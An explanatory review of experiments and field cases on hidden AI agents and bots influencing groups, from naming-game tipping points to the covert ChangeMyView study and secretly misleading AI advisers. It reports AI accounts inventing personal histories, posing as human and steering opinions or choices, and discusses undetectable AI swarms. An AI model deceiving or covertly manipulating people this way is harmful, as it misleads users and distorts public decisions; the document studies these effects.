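A single disagreeable teammate can spoil a ten-minute chat. Changing a convention is harder, because each member of the group has a reason to keep doing what the others do. Someone who starts using a new word for something, for example, will usually just confuse people.

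*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested how large a minority has to be to change an established convention. The researchers assigned 194 people to ten online groups of 20 to 30 members. In each round, the software paired members at random, showed them a picture of a face, and asked both to type a name for it. Each player gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. The picture never changed, and every group soon agreed on a name.

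Then a set of confederates, players who followed the researchers' instructions, all began typing the same new name, such as "Mary", and never stopped. The other members could not tell who the confederates were. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes the confederates as bots, though people could have done the same thing by typing "Mary" every time.

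In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the members, they failed to spread the new name, and on average only 6% of the other members were using it at the end. In the five groups with at least 25% confederates, most of the others switched. Minorities of 25% to 27% won over between 72% and 100% of the other members. In one pair of groups, the minorities differed by a single confederate, and only the larger minority succeeded.

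A minority this small can win because people go by what they have seen recently. *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018) describes a model in which each member remembers the last 12 names that partners used and picks the most common one. This rule predicted about 80% of the choices people made. A member has a 0.4% chance of having seen the new name in more than half of those 12 rounds if one partner in five uses it, and a 1.4% chance if one in four does. So a slightly larger minority more than triples the number of members who switch by chance. Those members then repeat the new name to others, which makes further switches more likely. The same positive feedback let robots tip a group of cockroaches. In long simulations of the model, the tipping point was about 24%.

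The tipping point depends on the assumptions, and Centola and colleagues say that 25% is not universal. If members remember 100 rounds instead of 12, the minority has to be about 40%. If they like the new convention twice as much as the old one, less than 10% is enough. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) gives 20% to 30% as the typical range in this line of research. In *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021), Iacopini, Petri and colleagues modelled people talking in groups instead of pairs and found that a very small minority can succeed if people are reluctant to change their views.

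*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) reports that committed minorities can also overturn conventions in groups made up only of language models, but need more members when the convention is a name the models favour. Groups running on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B abandoned an unpopular name without any committed minority.

### Language-model agents in groups of 24

Chen and colleagues told their agents only to earn as much as possible, unlike the confederates, who had orders to push one name. Each group had 24 members, of whom 0, 3, 8, 12 or 18 were LLM agents. They played a shape-description game for 40 rounds, and the software paid both partners more if their sentences were similar in meaning.

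These agents were less well hidden than the bots and AI teammates in the earlier experiments. Chen and colleagues told participants that any partner might be human or AI, and that the session might include no AIs. They did not say how many AIs there were or which partners were AIs.

The researchers measured agreement by comparing the meanings of every pair of members' final descriptions and averaging the results. A score of 1 would mean all the descriptions were the same. The last column shows how many of the pairs consisted of one person and one agent.

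| Agents among 24 members | Agreement score | Pairs with one person and one agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 23% |
| 8 | 0.53 | 46% |
| 12 | 0.59 | 52% |
| 18 | 0.73 | 39% |

Chen and colleagues divide these results into three regimes. With three agents, the group agreed slightly more than people did alone, and it agreed on a human kind of description. With eight or 12, people moved towards the agents' language more than the agents moved towards people's, but neither moved far enough for the group to agree well. With 18, agreement was strong again, but the group used the agents' kind of description.

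The descriptions that survived were very different. People tend to see pictures in abstract shapes, and the lasting words in the group with three agents included "rabbit" and "sit". In the group with 18, they included "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". On a scale from 0 to 1 for how much a description likened the shape to something real, the average was 0.80 with three agents and 0.05 with 18. The six people in the group with 18 agents also agreed less with the final description than people in the other group did, even though they had helped to produce it.

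Chen and colleagues write that when agents were a third of the group, they contributed 60.7% of the final words. The measure adjusts for the number of agents, so 50% would mean that agents and people contributed equally per head. 60.7% means that each agent used the surviving words about one and a half times as often as each person did when those words were new. Together, the agents would account for about 44% of those early uses. With agents at a third of the group, they influenced the underlying ideas less than their numbers alone would predict. With 18 agents, all the ideas that lasted had come from agents.

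#### Adoption and persistence

Adoption and persistence help explain how the agents came to have this influence. Adoption is how far a player's next description moves towards what their partner wrote, and persistence is how similar it stays to the player's own previous description. In the first 20 rounds, people adopted more than agents did. In the last 20, both adopted less and persisted more, but people changed much more than agents did.

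The agents also had an advantage because they all ran on the same model, so their first descriptions were alike. A person who meets five agents in a row sees much the same geometric description each time, whereas five people may give an agent five different descriptions, such as a rabbit, a dancer, a boat and two kinds of bird, so it has no single alternative to adopt.

Chen and colleagues tested the two habits by changing the agents' instructions in groups with eight agents. Telling the agents to stick to their own wording reduced agreement by a further 9.6% but greatly increased their influence over ideas relative to their influence over words. Telling them to imitate their partners hardly changed agreement and reduced their relative influence over ideas. A smaller model, which was less consistent from round to round, did not disrupt its group much. Agreement was 0.73, slightly above the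 score for people alone.

The eight stubborn agents made up a third of the 24 members, well above the 25% that was enough in the naming game, yet they did not win the group over. The payments probably explain some of this. In the naming game, all the confederates used the same name, and a near miss cost money. In the description game, each agent kept to its own version, and a partly similar sentence still earned something, so people had less reason to give in.

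#### One group for each number of agents

The study lists 24, 21, 16, 12 and 6 people for its five conditions, which is exactly enough for one group of 24 in each once the agents are counted. This is a serious weakness because members of the same group influence one another, and the very small p-values the researchers report come from comparing members within the groups. If one person had thought of a catchy description early on, the whole group might have reached a different result. With only one all-human group, nobody can say whether its score of 0.70 is typical.

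The drop in agreement with eight agents is better supported than the other results, because the groups with stubborn and imitative agents also had eight agents and agreed poorly. The drop is also consistent with *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), an experiment with pairs in which people matched with an AI often proposed a convention that the AI did not adopt.

However, the way the score is calculated may exaggerate this pattern. If people agreed well with people, agents agreed well with agents, and neither group influenced the other, the average would still fall as mixed pairs became more common and rise again once most members were agents. In the group with 18 agents, 55% of the compared pairs were two agents and 5% were two people, so a high score there is weak evidence that the people agreed with one another. The mix of pairs can't explain the whole pattern, though,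 because people in that group did move towards the agents' language.

### A simulated debate

People lose nothing by agreeing on how to describe a shape, but their political opinions are harder to change. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* reports a simulation of political opinions in which every simulated person was a language model. The researchers gave 200 simulated people the starting opinions of real Reddit users, along with a measure of how often those users had changed their minds. They then added 80 agents that argued against the majority for 50 rounds.

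| Topic | Position the agents argued for | Simulated people holding it without agents | With 80 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | Against | 2.0% | 35.2% |
| Brexit | In favour | 8.0% | 29.5% |
| Abortion | Against | 7.5% | 20.0% |
| Feminism | Against | 0.0% | 0.5% |

The agents had their greatest success on capitalism, even though 89% of the simulated people ended up in favour of it without agents, the largest majority among the three topics where most people were in favour. This doesn't fit very well with the researchers' view that the agents did best where the existing consensus was weak. Something else about the topics, or about what the model had learned of them, must have mattered.

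In further runs on abortion, 5 or 20 agents had no detectable effect among 200 simulated people, but 40 did. When the researchers removed 80 agents after round 10, opposition to abortion ended about 1 percentage point higher than normal, compared with 5.5 points when they removed them after round 30. An operator might therefore be able to remove its accounts before anyone looked for them and still leave some of the effect behind.

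Another run is hard to reconcile with a threshold of 40 agents. The researchers put a single agent among 50 simulated people and varied how many of them saw its posts. The share who ended up opposed to abortion was 10.4% when nobody saw the posts and 42.9% when everybody did, a larger change than 80 agents had produced among 200. If this is right, the number of people who see an agent's posts may matter more than the number of agents.

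These figures are not predictions about people. The researchers checked that their simulated users expressed and changed opinions somewhat as the original Reddit users had, but they did not check whether real people respond to a coordinated campaign as the simulated users did. A language model given a short profile has no friends who share its politics and loses nothing by changing its opinion, so it may respond differently from a person.

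### Speed, mood, wording and belief

The studies measured such different things that a single answer to how far hidden agents can steer a group would be misleading.

| Study | Share of members who were agents or confederates | What changed | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirado and Christakis | 15% | Speed | 20 with the successful bots, 30 with people only |
| Yan and colleagues | 33% or 67% | Mood and discussion quality | 572 |
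| Centola and colleagues | About 15% to 35% | A name | 10 |
| Chen and colleagues | 12.5% to 75% | Wording | 1 for each share |
| *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* | 29% in the main runs | Stated beliefs | Simulation only |

None of the experiments with people tested whether hidden agents changed participants' existing opinions. The self-driving car task came closest, but its raters scored how well people reasoned, not which side they took. The evidence that hidden agents can influence a group's speed, mood and conventions is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they can influence beliefs.

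The agents also made up a large share of these groups. On a forum with 100,000 active members, a quarter would be 25,000 accounts. But nobody on a large forum sees everyone's posts, and in a thread with 12 commenters, a quarter is only three accounts. It is uncertain whether three would be enough to influence the others, since members bring habits from the rest of the forum.

The description game also complicates the view that rules should target coordination. Those agents all promoted geometric language because they ran on the same model, though nobody had told them to promote it or to work together. Similarly, six people who each asked the same model to speak for them could appear to have agreed independently, even though no operator had organised them.

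Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, found the same kind of alignment in a traffic game. Players chose between two roads, and each road became slower as more players used it. Every day, a message named the road that had been less crowded and warned that many drivers might now switch to it. In groups of 50 AI agents, nearly all avoided that road and crowded onto the other. Their trips took 95 minutes on average, compared with 60 if they had split evenly.

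The researchers then ran 24 mixed groups, in which people knew that some players were AIs but not which ones. As the number of agents rose, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. In groups with 15 agents and 5 people, the people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80.

People gained by doing the opposite of the agents in this game, whereas the naming and description games paid them to match their partners. Paying people to agree is a good way to study conventions, but the results probably overstate how readily people would follow hidden agents without that incentive.

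## What hidden accounts have done in real online communities

People on a real platform can scroll past whatever a hidden agent posts, and nobody pays them to agree with it. The agent's operator also has to find readers before influencing anyone. Field studies are therefore a harder test of hidden agents than laboratory games, but researchers control less in the field and often can't tell who saw what.

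### Bots and troll accounts on Twitter

*Evidence of complex contagion of information in social media* (Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) describes an early field experiment that used 39 Twitter bots to spread cheerful habits. The bots gathered about 25,000 followers, mostly around San Francisco, and worked together to promote new hashtags such as #getyourflushot and #highfiveastranger.

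The researchers compared two explanations of how a hashtag spreads. In the first, each exposure gives a person the same chance, p, of using it, so the chance after k exposures is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 2%, five exposures give a chance of about 10%, whether they come from one account or five. In the second, the chance depends on how many different accounts the person sees using the hashtag. The second fitted the data better.

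This means an operator can achieve more with five accounts than with one account that posts the same message five times, which makes consensus worth faking. But using a hashtag takes little effort, and the experiment did not measure how many people got a flu shot.

During the 2016 US presidential campaign, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, ran Twitter accounts that pretended to belong to Americans. Paid staff wrote many of the posts, so the accounts were hidden but often not artificial agents. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) looked for effects on political opinions. They surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users more than once during the campaign and worked out which of the Russian posts could have appeared in their feeds.

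One study found no measurable relationship between exposure to posts from Russian accounts and changes in people's attitudes, political polarisation or voting. Only 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures, and the most exposed were strong Republicans, many of whom presumably already planned to vote for Donald Trump. Users also saw far more posts from news organisations and politicians than from the Russian accounts.

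The study shows that an operator can publish a great deal without reaching many people whose minds the posts might change. It doesn't prove that the campaign had no effect, because it covered only one platform, could have missed a small change, and did not randomly assign anyone to see the posts.

### How the ChangeMyView experiment worked

The University of Zurich researchers found a ready audience on ChangeMyView, a forum where people ask strangers to change their minds. The forum also keeps a public record of persuasion. When a comment changes or seriously challenges the view of the person who started a discussion, that person can award the commenter a mark called a delta (∆).

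The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025 and used 34 accounts. For each comment, according to Jaidka and Ahmed, language models drafted 16 replies to a post, another model compared the drafts in a tournament, and the system posted the winning draft on the forum after a random delay.

The comments belonged to three conditions:

- Generic comments came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, all widely used models at the time.
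- Personalised comments came from the same models, which also received a profile of the poster inferred from earlier posts.
- Community-aligned comments came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further on comments that had earned deltas.

All three conditions hid the use of AI, so the experiment can't show whether concealment made the comments more persuasive.

The accounts also had no shared cause, since they argued against whatever each poster believed. They rarely appeared together, as the surviving archive contains 1,532 comments across 1,515 discussions. The experiment therefore tested whether a hidden agent could persuade an individual, not whether several agents could steer the forum by appearing to agree.

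Many accounts invented personal histories that suited their arguments. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, one claimed to have been a surrogate mother while arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy. Others posed as doctors, lawyers and veterans. Some took extreme positions, and one argued for killing people born with severe disabilities.

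Reddit suspended the accounts after the moderators told the forum about them in April 2025. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning, but said that it had no authority to block publication and that doing so would be out of proportion to the importance of the findings. The researchers withdrew public access to their unpublished draft, but Retraction Watch kept a copy. Reddit allowed the moderators to release an archive of the comments.

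### Were the accounts more persuasive than people?

The draft reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, but the archive contains 1,532 comments from 33 accounts. The archive is therefore missing 251 comments and one account. Most likely, some comments had disappeared before the moderators released it, perhaps because Reddit or the moderators had removed them. The archive includes comments from five Reddit forums, so the number from ChangeMyView may be slightly lower than 1,532.

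The draft claims that the accounts were three to six times as persuasive as human users, based on these success rates:

| Source of comments | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18% |
| Generic AI | 17% |
| Community-aligned AI | About 9% |
| Human users | About 3% |

The 9% figure is an inference from the claim that the least successful condition did three times as well as people.

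These rates seem too high for the totals, because 137 deltas from 1,783 comments is only 7.7%. The gap probably arises because the study excluded deleted posts, a choice Munger criticised. If that exclusion removed half of the comments and none of the deltas, the rate would double to about 15%, almost exactly the average of the three AI conditions.

Munger could be right that excluding deleted discussions inflated the AI's success rate, because people may be more likely to delete a discussion if they found the replies annoying or unconvincing than if they had publicly changed their minds. Even so, 7.7% would be more than twice the human rate of 3%, if the two were calculated in comparable ways.

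A bigger problem is that the 3% comes from ordinary comments, including some that only corrected a detail or asked a question and some that were written quickly. Each AI comment was the best of 16 drafts written to win a delta, and, as Munger objected, it could contain invented evidence. A person who took as much care and was as willing to make things up might have done equally well.

The number of replies also affects the success rate. If a post attracts 30 comments and its writer awards one delta, the success rate is only 3%, even though the writer's mind has changed. Many of the other 29 commenters may have made the same good point too late. To compare AI with people fairly, researchers would have to look at comments of similar length posted in the same discussions at about the same time.

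The draft also reports that the personalised AI had a higher success rate than 99% of the individual human users in the comparison. This rank is only impressive if those users had written enough comments for their own rates to be reliable, because people who comment rarely can easily reach a high rate by luck. If every user had a 3% chance of a delta per comment, about 74% of those who wrote ten comments would have none, while between 3% and 4% would have at least two. Users with two or more would have a success rate of at least 20%, which is higher than the AI's.

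Jaidka and Ahmed mention publicly reported totals of 6 to 12 deltas per account. These must be totals for only the more successful accounts, since 137 deltas across 34 accounts is an average of about four.

The comparison between the AI conditions is more informative, because all the comments went through the same procedure. Personalised comments did only one percentage point better than generic ones, so profiling people from their old posts, which was among the most intrusive things the researchers did, seems to have gained them almost nothing. Surprisingly, training a model on the forum's successful comments apparently made it much less persuasive, and the reason is unclear from the results.

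A delta is also weak evidence of what someone will believe a month later. People can award one to concede a small point, or because they enjoyed the argument. Deltas also don't measure the effect on people who read the discussion without taking part, and there may be many of them.

Much stronger evidence that AI can argue better than people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, compared recent models with champion debaters and professional political canvassers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that the models moved people's views about five points further than the experts across nearly 20,000 conversations. The experts were trying hard to persuade, unlike many of the people behind the 3% figure on ChangeMyView. But the participants had agreed to a conversation,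 whereas forum members can choose not to read a comment.

### What the ChangeMyView accounts wrote

Researchers can use the archive to study the comments without relying on the draft's success rates. Jaidka and Ahmed used the language model Llama 3.3 70B to label the methods of persuasion in each of the 1,532 comments.

| What the comment did | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreed with the poster or corrected them | 93.3% |
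| Cited an outside source, such as a law or research report | 74.8% |
| Conceded a point or partly agreed | 72.6% |
| Appealed to personal experience | 64.7% |
| Referred to the poster's identity or background | 46.1% |
| Claimed an identity for the writer | 42.9% |
| Claimed formal qualifications | 3.9% |

The first and third shares add up to almost 166%, so at least about 66% of the comments both conceded something and disagreed. Admitting first that the other person has a point is a familiar way to argue. It makes the writer seem reasonable and the criticism that follows easier to accept.

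If the labels are right, nearly two-thirds of the comments appealed to personal experience, which must have been invented because software has none. The supposed abuse counsellor and rape survivor were therefore extreme examples of something the accounts did routinely. Most of the inventions were probably more ordinary. One comment, for example, began a point with "I work in tech" and described thoughtful construction workers the writer had supposedly met.

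The Decoder suggests that the false identities were part of the personalised condition. If the three conditions were about the same size, that can't be the whole explanation, because 42.9% of comments claimed an identity and only about a third would have been personalised. The archive doesn't record each comment's condition, so nobody can use it to check this directly.

Jaidka and Ahmed also looked for wording that encourages mental shortcuts. The most common kind, in 43.8% of comments, used a vivid example as evidence that something happens often. In 40.5%, the comment treated something as likely because it fitted a stereotype or made a coherent story. Their summary prominently features confirmation bias, which here meant dismissing evidence against one's own position. It appeared in 24.4% of comments, making it the fifth most common of the eight shortcuts they studied.

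Two people checked 400 of the shortcut labels and agreed with the model about 95% of the time. The model was probably less accurate on the rest, because the researchers had already used the two reviewers' comments on this sample to improve its instructions. The researchers checked the identity labels less thoroughly, reviewing 100 cases.

In earlier studies of ChangeMyView, most human counter-arguments made no claim to authority, and people agreed and disagreed about equally often. Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that the agents reversed this usual human pattern. However, the human comments came from other discussions, and Jaidka and Ahmed say that agents and humans still need to be compared within the same discussions.

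This gap could matter a lot because the topic affects how people write. A discussion of rent control might attract citations from everybody, while one about grief might attract personal stories. The forum also requires direct replies to challenge the original post, although people further down a discussion may agree with one another. If the human samples include those later replies, the agents could look unusually argumentative just because they followed the rule. Until someone compares agent and human comments from the same discussions, the figures are better evidence of what the agents did than of how they differed from people.

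The analysis also does not link these tactics to deltas. It shows that invented experience was common, but not that it changed more minds than an honest argument would have.

### False responses to a consultation on vapes

Automated accounts can also influence a decision without persuading anyone. In October 2023, the British government held a public consultation on creating a "smokefree generation" and reducing vaping by young people, including a proposal to restrict the sale of disposable vapes. Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore examined the responses for the journal *Tobacco Control*, and the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) describes their findings.

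The UK government received 118,756 responses to its consultation on disposable vapes and classified 90,835 of them, or 76%, as coming from bots. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that all the suspected bots left the boxes for written answers blank and only chose from lists. All but two answered just three questions, and more than 99.9% of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes.

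If officials had counted every response, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions. Among the 27,921 responses left after the removals, 79.6% supported the restrictions. The government disregarded the suspected bot responses in its decision, and the ban went ahead.

Officials removed the false responses before announcing the result. In a parliamentary answer republished on the website Parallel Parliament, a minister said the consultation had received "nearly 28,000 responses", which matches the total without the 90,000 from bots. The scale of the interference became widely known only when the study appeared in October 2026.

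The respondents couldn't see one another's answers, so they couldn't copy each other. The false responses could work only by misleading the officials who counted them. Such a campaign needs a large number of entries that nobody checks, but it doesn't need conversation or believable characters.

The campaign was also crude. According to the government's report, the suspected responses were often duplicates, arrived rapidly from a few internet addresses, and contained data that didn't fit the way people filled in the form. The comments sent to Southern California's air-quality agency in 2025 probably did more damage, though there were fewer than a quarter as many, because officials appear to have taken them seriously when making their decision.

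Maani and Gilmore could not check the government's classification because the government refused to release the technical data behind it, citing exemptions in the freedom of information law. They also could not identify the sender. They consider the pattern consistent with earlier attempts by the tobacco industry to influence consultations, but say the evidence does not show who was responsible or who paid.

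The Guardian called the responses "AI bots", but the study does not. A simple program can tick the same three boxes 90,000 times, and all of the reported evidence can be explained without a language model. The case is stronger evidence that fake responses can distort a public decision than that LLM agents have distorted one.

### State campaigns and the search for AI swarms

Some recent influence campaigns are confirmed to have used language models. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned ChatGPT accounts connected with operations from Russia and Iran (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026).

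The Russian operators set up a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to forge documents that they presented as leaks. Some of the resulting claims spread widely enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets. They also posted AI-written comments on social media, but these seem to have attracted little attention.

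The comments were the part of the Iranian campaign most like hidden agents in a group, and apparently the least successful. The other tactics relied on the credibility of a research centre or a news outlet, so they did not need an unknown account to win an argument. These descriptions come from OpenAI, which can see how people used its model but knows less about who later read or believed the output.

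People still made many of the important decisions in these operations. The AI swarms that Schroeder and colleagues warned about in *Science* would need much less human direction. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) later wrote in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that there is no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are carrying out influence operations at scale.

The article turns the description in *Science* into a definition that researchers can test, and adds that the agents must divide the work among themselves. None of the cases described here meets the whole definition. The ChangeMyView accounts had lasting identities but did not work together toward a common goal. The vape responses show coordination but, as far as anyone knows, no adaptation. In the campaigns OpenAI described, people used AI to produce material.

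Schroeder and colleagues expect the first operations to combine people, who supply local knowledge and access to audiences, with AI, which translates, varies the wording and maintains characters. They cite a state-backed campaign that began publishing more articles when it adopted AI. In a survey experiment, researchers detected no loss of credibility. Small models running on ordinary computers have also made it cheaper and faster to write short political messages for different characters, though nobody has tested these models in a real coordinated campaign.

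The lack of evidence for swarms of hidden agents is less reassuring than it would be for a visible activity. A competent swarm would be designed to look like unconnected people, and investigators are more likely to discover careless operators than careful ones. It is reasonable to conclude that large autonomous swarms are unproven, but not that nobody is running a small one, since the parts needed to build one already exist.

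Hidden accounts might also influence people who never go online. Schroeder and colleagues discuss African countries where many people get news from the radio and only a minority use the internet. That minority includes many journalists, politicians and teachers. If they mistake false accounts for public opinion, a radio presenter may repeat the accounts' claims to listeners who cannot see where they began. As in the vape consultation, the operator benefits by misleading the people who report or count opinions.

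### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argues secretly

Tadepalli argues that if AI is as persuasive in the world as it is in experiments, its effects should be visible by now, because every political campaign and intelligence agency can use it. He finds no such effects. But a successful hidden campaign may leave little to see, and election results have too many causes for anyone to notice a small effect that an experiment could measure directly.

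In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, but the third then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

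Eight weeks of secret persuasion shifted people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, those shifts equal about 1 and 21 percentage points.

The sample is large enough to rule out a big effect from the secret arguments. If the three groups were about equal, each had roughly 1,050 people, and a simple comparison of two groups would have a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations. Even at the upper end of that margin, the secret arguments would have moved people by about 0.12 standard deviations, a third as much as the open conversation. But the open conversation came after the period of ordinary use, so its effect may have had less time to fade.

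Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracy, because researchers make sure a political conversation happens, whereas a chatbot can't force its users into one. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet, for example, may never mention economic policy.

The result doesn't transfer directly to hidden agents, because everyone in the experiment knew they were using a chatbot. The experimenters concealed what the chatbot was trying to do, not that it was artificial. Several other differences affect what it can tell us about an account on a forum:

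- A forum account can look for people who are already discussing its subject, while the chatbot had to wait for its user to mention it. This would make the forum account more effective.
- A forum account can claim to have lost a job because of the policy. Readers may accept such a story from someone they think is human, but a known chatbot has no life to describe.
- Several accounts can make an opinion look popular. The chatbot was a single voice, so the experiment says nothing about synthetic consensus.
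- Forum members can ignore an unknown account. The chatbot's users had at least chosen to read its answers.

Passing as human could also make an agent less persuasive. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which people discussed everyday questions, such as whether to exercise in the morning or evening. A language model wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants they were talking to another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many saw no point in arguing with an AI because they thought its opinion was fixed.

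Members of ChangeMyView go there to argue, so they might defend their views more vigorously against someone who appears human. But a disguised agent can also describe a personal trauma or make it look as though a crowd agrees, and Tomaino's participants encountered neither. Kalla's result is good evidence that small amounts of hidden argument from a familiar chatbot do little to change settled political views, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of a group of accounts that all appear to be human.

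A hidden purpose can have a large effect when people want advice and have no firm opinion. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues. The 233 participants rated options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had secret instructions to promote a worse option.

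The misleading advisers increased people's preference for worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 points in emotional ones. In the financial decisions, 86.8% of people who used one kind of misleading adviser and 78.9% of those who used the other still called it helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser.

The participants had asked for help with imaginary decisions and had little reason to resist the advisers, whereas someone choosing a real fitness tracker might read several reviews. Still, a hidden account that recommends products to newcomers on a hobby forum is more like those advisers than like a chatbot trying to change someone's politics. Hidden agents may therefore be useful to companies even if they disappoint political operators.

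## What disclosure changes

Telling people that a member of their group is artificial may weaken the agent's influence. This protects them from a misleading agent but also makes a helpful one less useful. To measure the effect, researchers present the same agent or text under different labels and compare how people respond.

### Bots that do better when people think they are human

*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) used a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players separately choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Each pair played at least 50 rounds, so players could reward or punish their partner's earlier choices.

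The researchers recruited 698 people online and varied both what the partner was and what they told participants it was:

| Actual partner | Told it was human | Told it was a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 170 people | 180 people |
| Bot | 160 people | 188 people |

The bots used a learning algorithm called S++, which rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes prolonged defection. Across all conditions, whatever the researchers had told them, people cooperated 46% of the time with bots and 41% with humans. Cooperation between humans declined during the game, while bots kept their human partners cooperating at a steady rate.

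People cooperated less with a partner they believed was a bot, whether or not it was one. For real bots, the difference was about ten percentage points. Given the sizes of the two groups, people must have cooperated roughly 51% of the time with bots they thought were human and 41% of the time with bots they knew were bots. Disclosure therefore cancelled the bots' advantage. People also cooperated less with a disclosed bot than with a partner they knew was human. Disclosed bots caught up late in the game only because cooperation between humans had declined so much.

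Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues call this a trade-off between transparency and efficiency. People lost out as well as the bots, because those who cooperated more with the bots tended to earn more.

The gap was not significant in the first round, but it was in the second and third, even after the researchers controlled for the partner's earlier choices. The bots' algorithm, S++, may then have widened the gap. It lowers its earnings target after rounds that fall short of it, and a lower target makes it less likely to attempt mutual cooperation. Part of the ten-point loss may therefore come from how the bots responded to less cooperative partners.

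The researchers truthfully told another 190 people that their partner was a bot, and added that people seemed to do better if they treated it like a human. This made essentially no difference. Incentives may work better than advice. Yasseri and colleagues cite later experiments in which rewards and punishments reduced people's bias against partners they assumed were machines.

### Two kinds of bot that still worked when disclosed

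Shirado and Christakis tested disclosure in their colouring game, in which linked players have to choose different colours. They recruited 340 more people for 20 new games, each with 17 people and three of the slightly random, well-connected bots that had worked best when hidden. These games used the same networks as the 20 earlier games with those bots, but now a "B" marked each bot on its neighbours' screens. The players did not know how the bots chose colours.

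Groups typically took 153.4 seconds when they could identify the bots and 103.1 seconds when they could not. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.435), but 20 games were too few to rule out a real delay, since games with hidden bots had taken between 11 seconds and the full five minutes. The follow-up is good evidence that people can work with bots they know about, but not that disclosure has no drawbacks.

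One player concentrated on the human neighbours, suspecting that the bots more or less knew what they were doing. Another kept changing colour to help the bots resolve conflicts with their other neighbours.

In the experiments reported in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, groups of four or five people in Britain spent ten minutes discussing whether healthcare should use AI. After two, five and eight minutes, an agent called ArgumentBot posted an argument that nobody had mentioned, phrased as a question beginning "Have you considered". It picked each argument from a list that the researchers had compiled from the answers of 66 experts.

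The second experiment, in December 2024, had 2,611 participants. Some groups had no bot, and in the others the bot appeared under one of four names. The researchers removed the bot's messages and used a language model to count the different arguments people made.

| Name of the bot | Different arguments per group | Effect on arguments per person, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| No bot | 15.4 | – |
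| Alex (Moderator) | 17.4 | +0.23 |
| Alex (AI Moderator) | 16.6 | +0.15 |
| Alex | 16.2 | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Alex (AI Participant) | 16.4 | +0.06 (not significant) |

The moderator still broadened the discussion when people knew it was an AI. Its effect was about a third smaller than the unlabelled moderator's, but this difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.573).

Plain "Alex" was the version most like a hidden agent. It had worked in the first experiment, which had 1,786 participants, but in the second it had no detectable effect on the number of arguments each person made. Posing as an ordinary member therefore gave the bot no detectable advantage there that disclosure could take away. The bot's role seems to have mattered more, perhaps because people expect a moderator to raise new points, or because the software highlighted moderators' messages in orange.

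With the bot present, people also felt that members had less opportunity to contribute. This was true under all four of the bot's names, with or without the AI label. However, the bot did not measurably change how evenly members contributed.

### Labels on persuasive messages

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,601 Americans. Each read an AI-written message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and did not tell the rest who wrote it.

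On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far they changed their minds. The estimated difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The AI label also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

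Earlier research often suggested that labels would have a larger effect. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes several studies in which people rated messages or their authors lower after learning that AI was involved. But a reader can think less of a source and still adopt its opinion. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people discussed a personal dispute with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as justified. Some saw a warning that the chatbot was sycophantic, and one version of the warning also described the harm this can do. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot, but not its effect on how right they felt or whether they wanted to repair the relationship.

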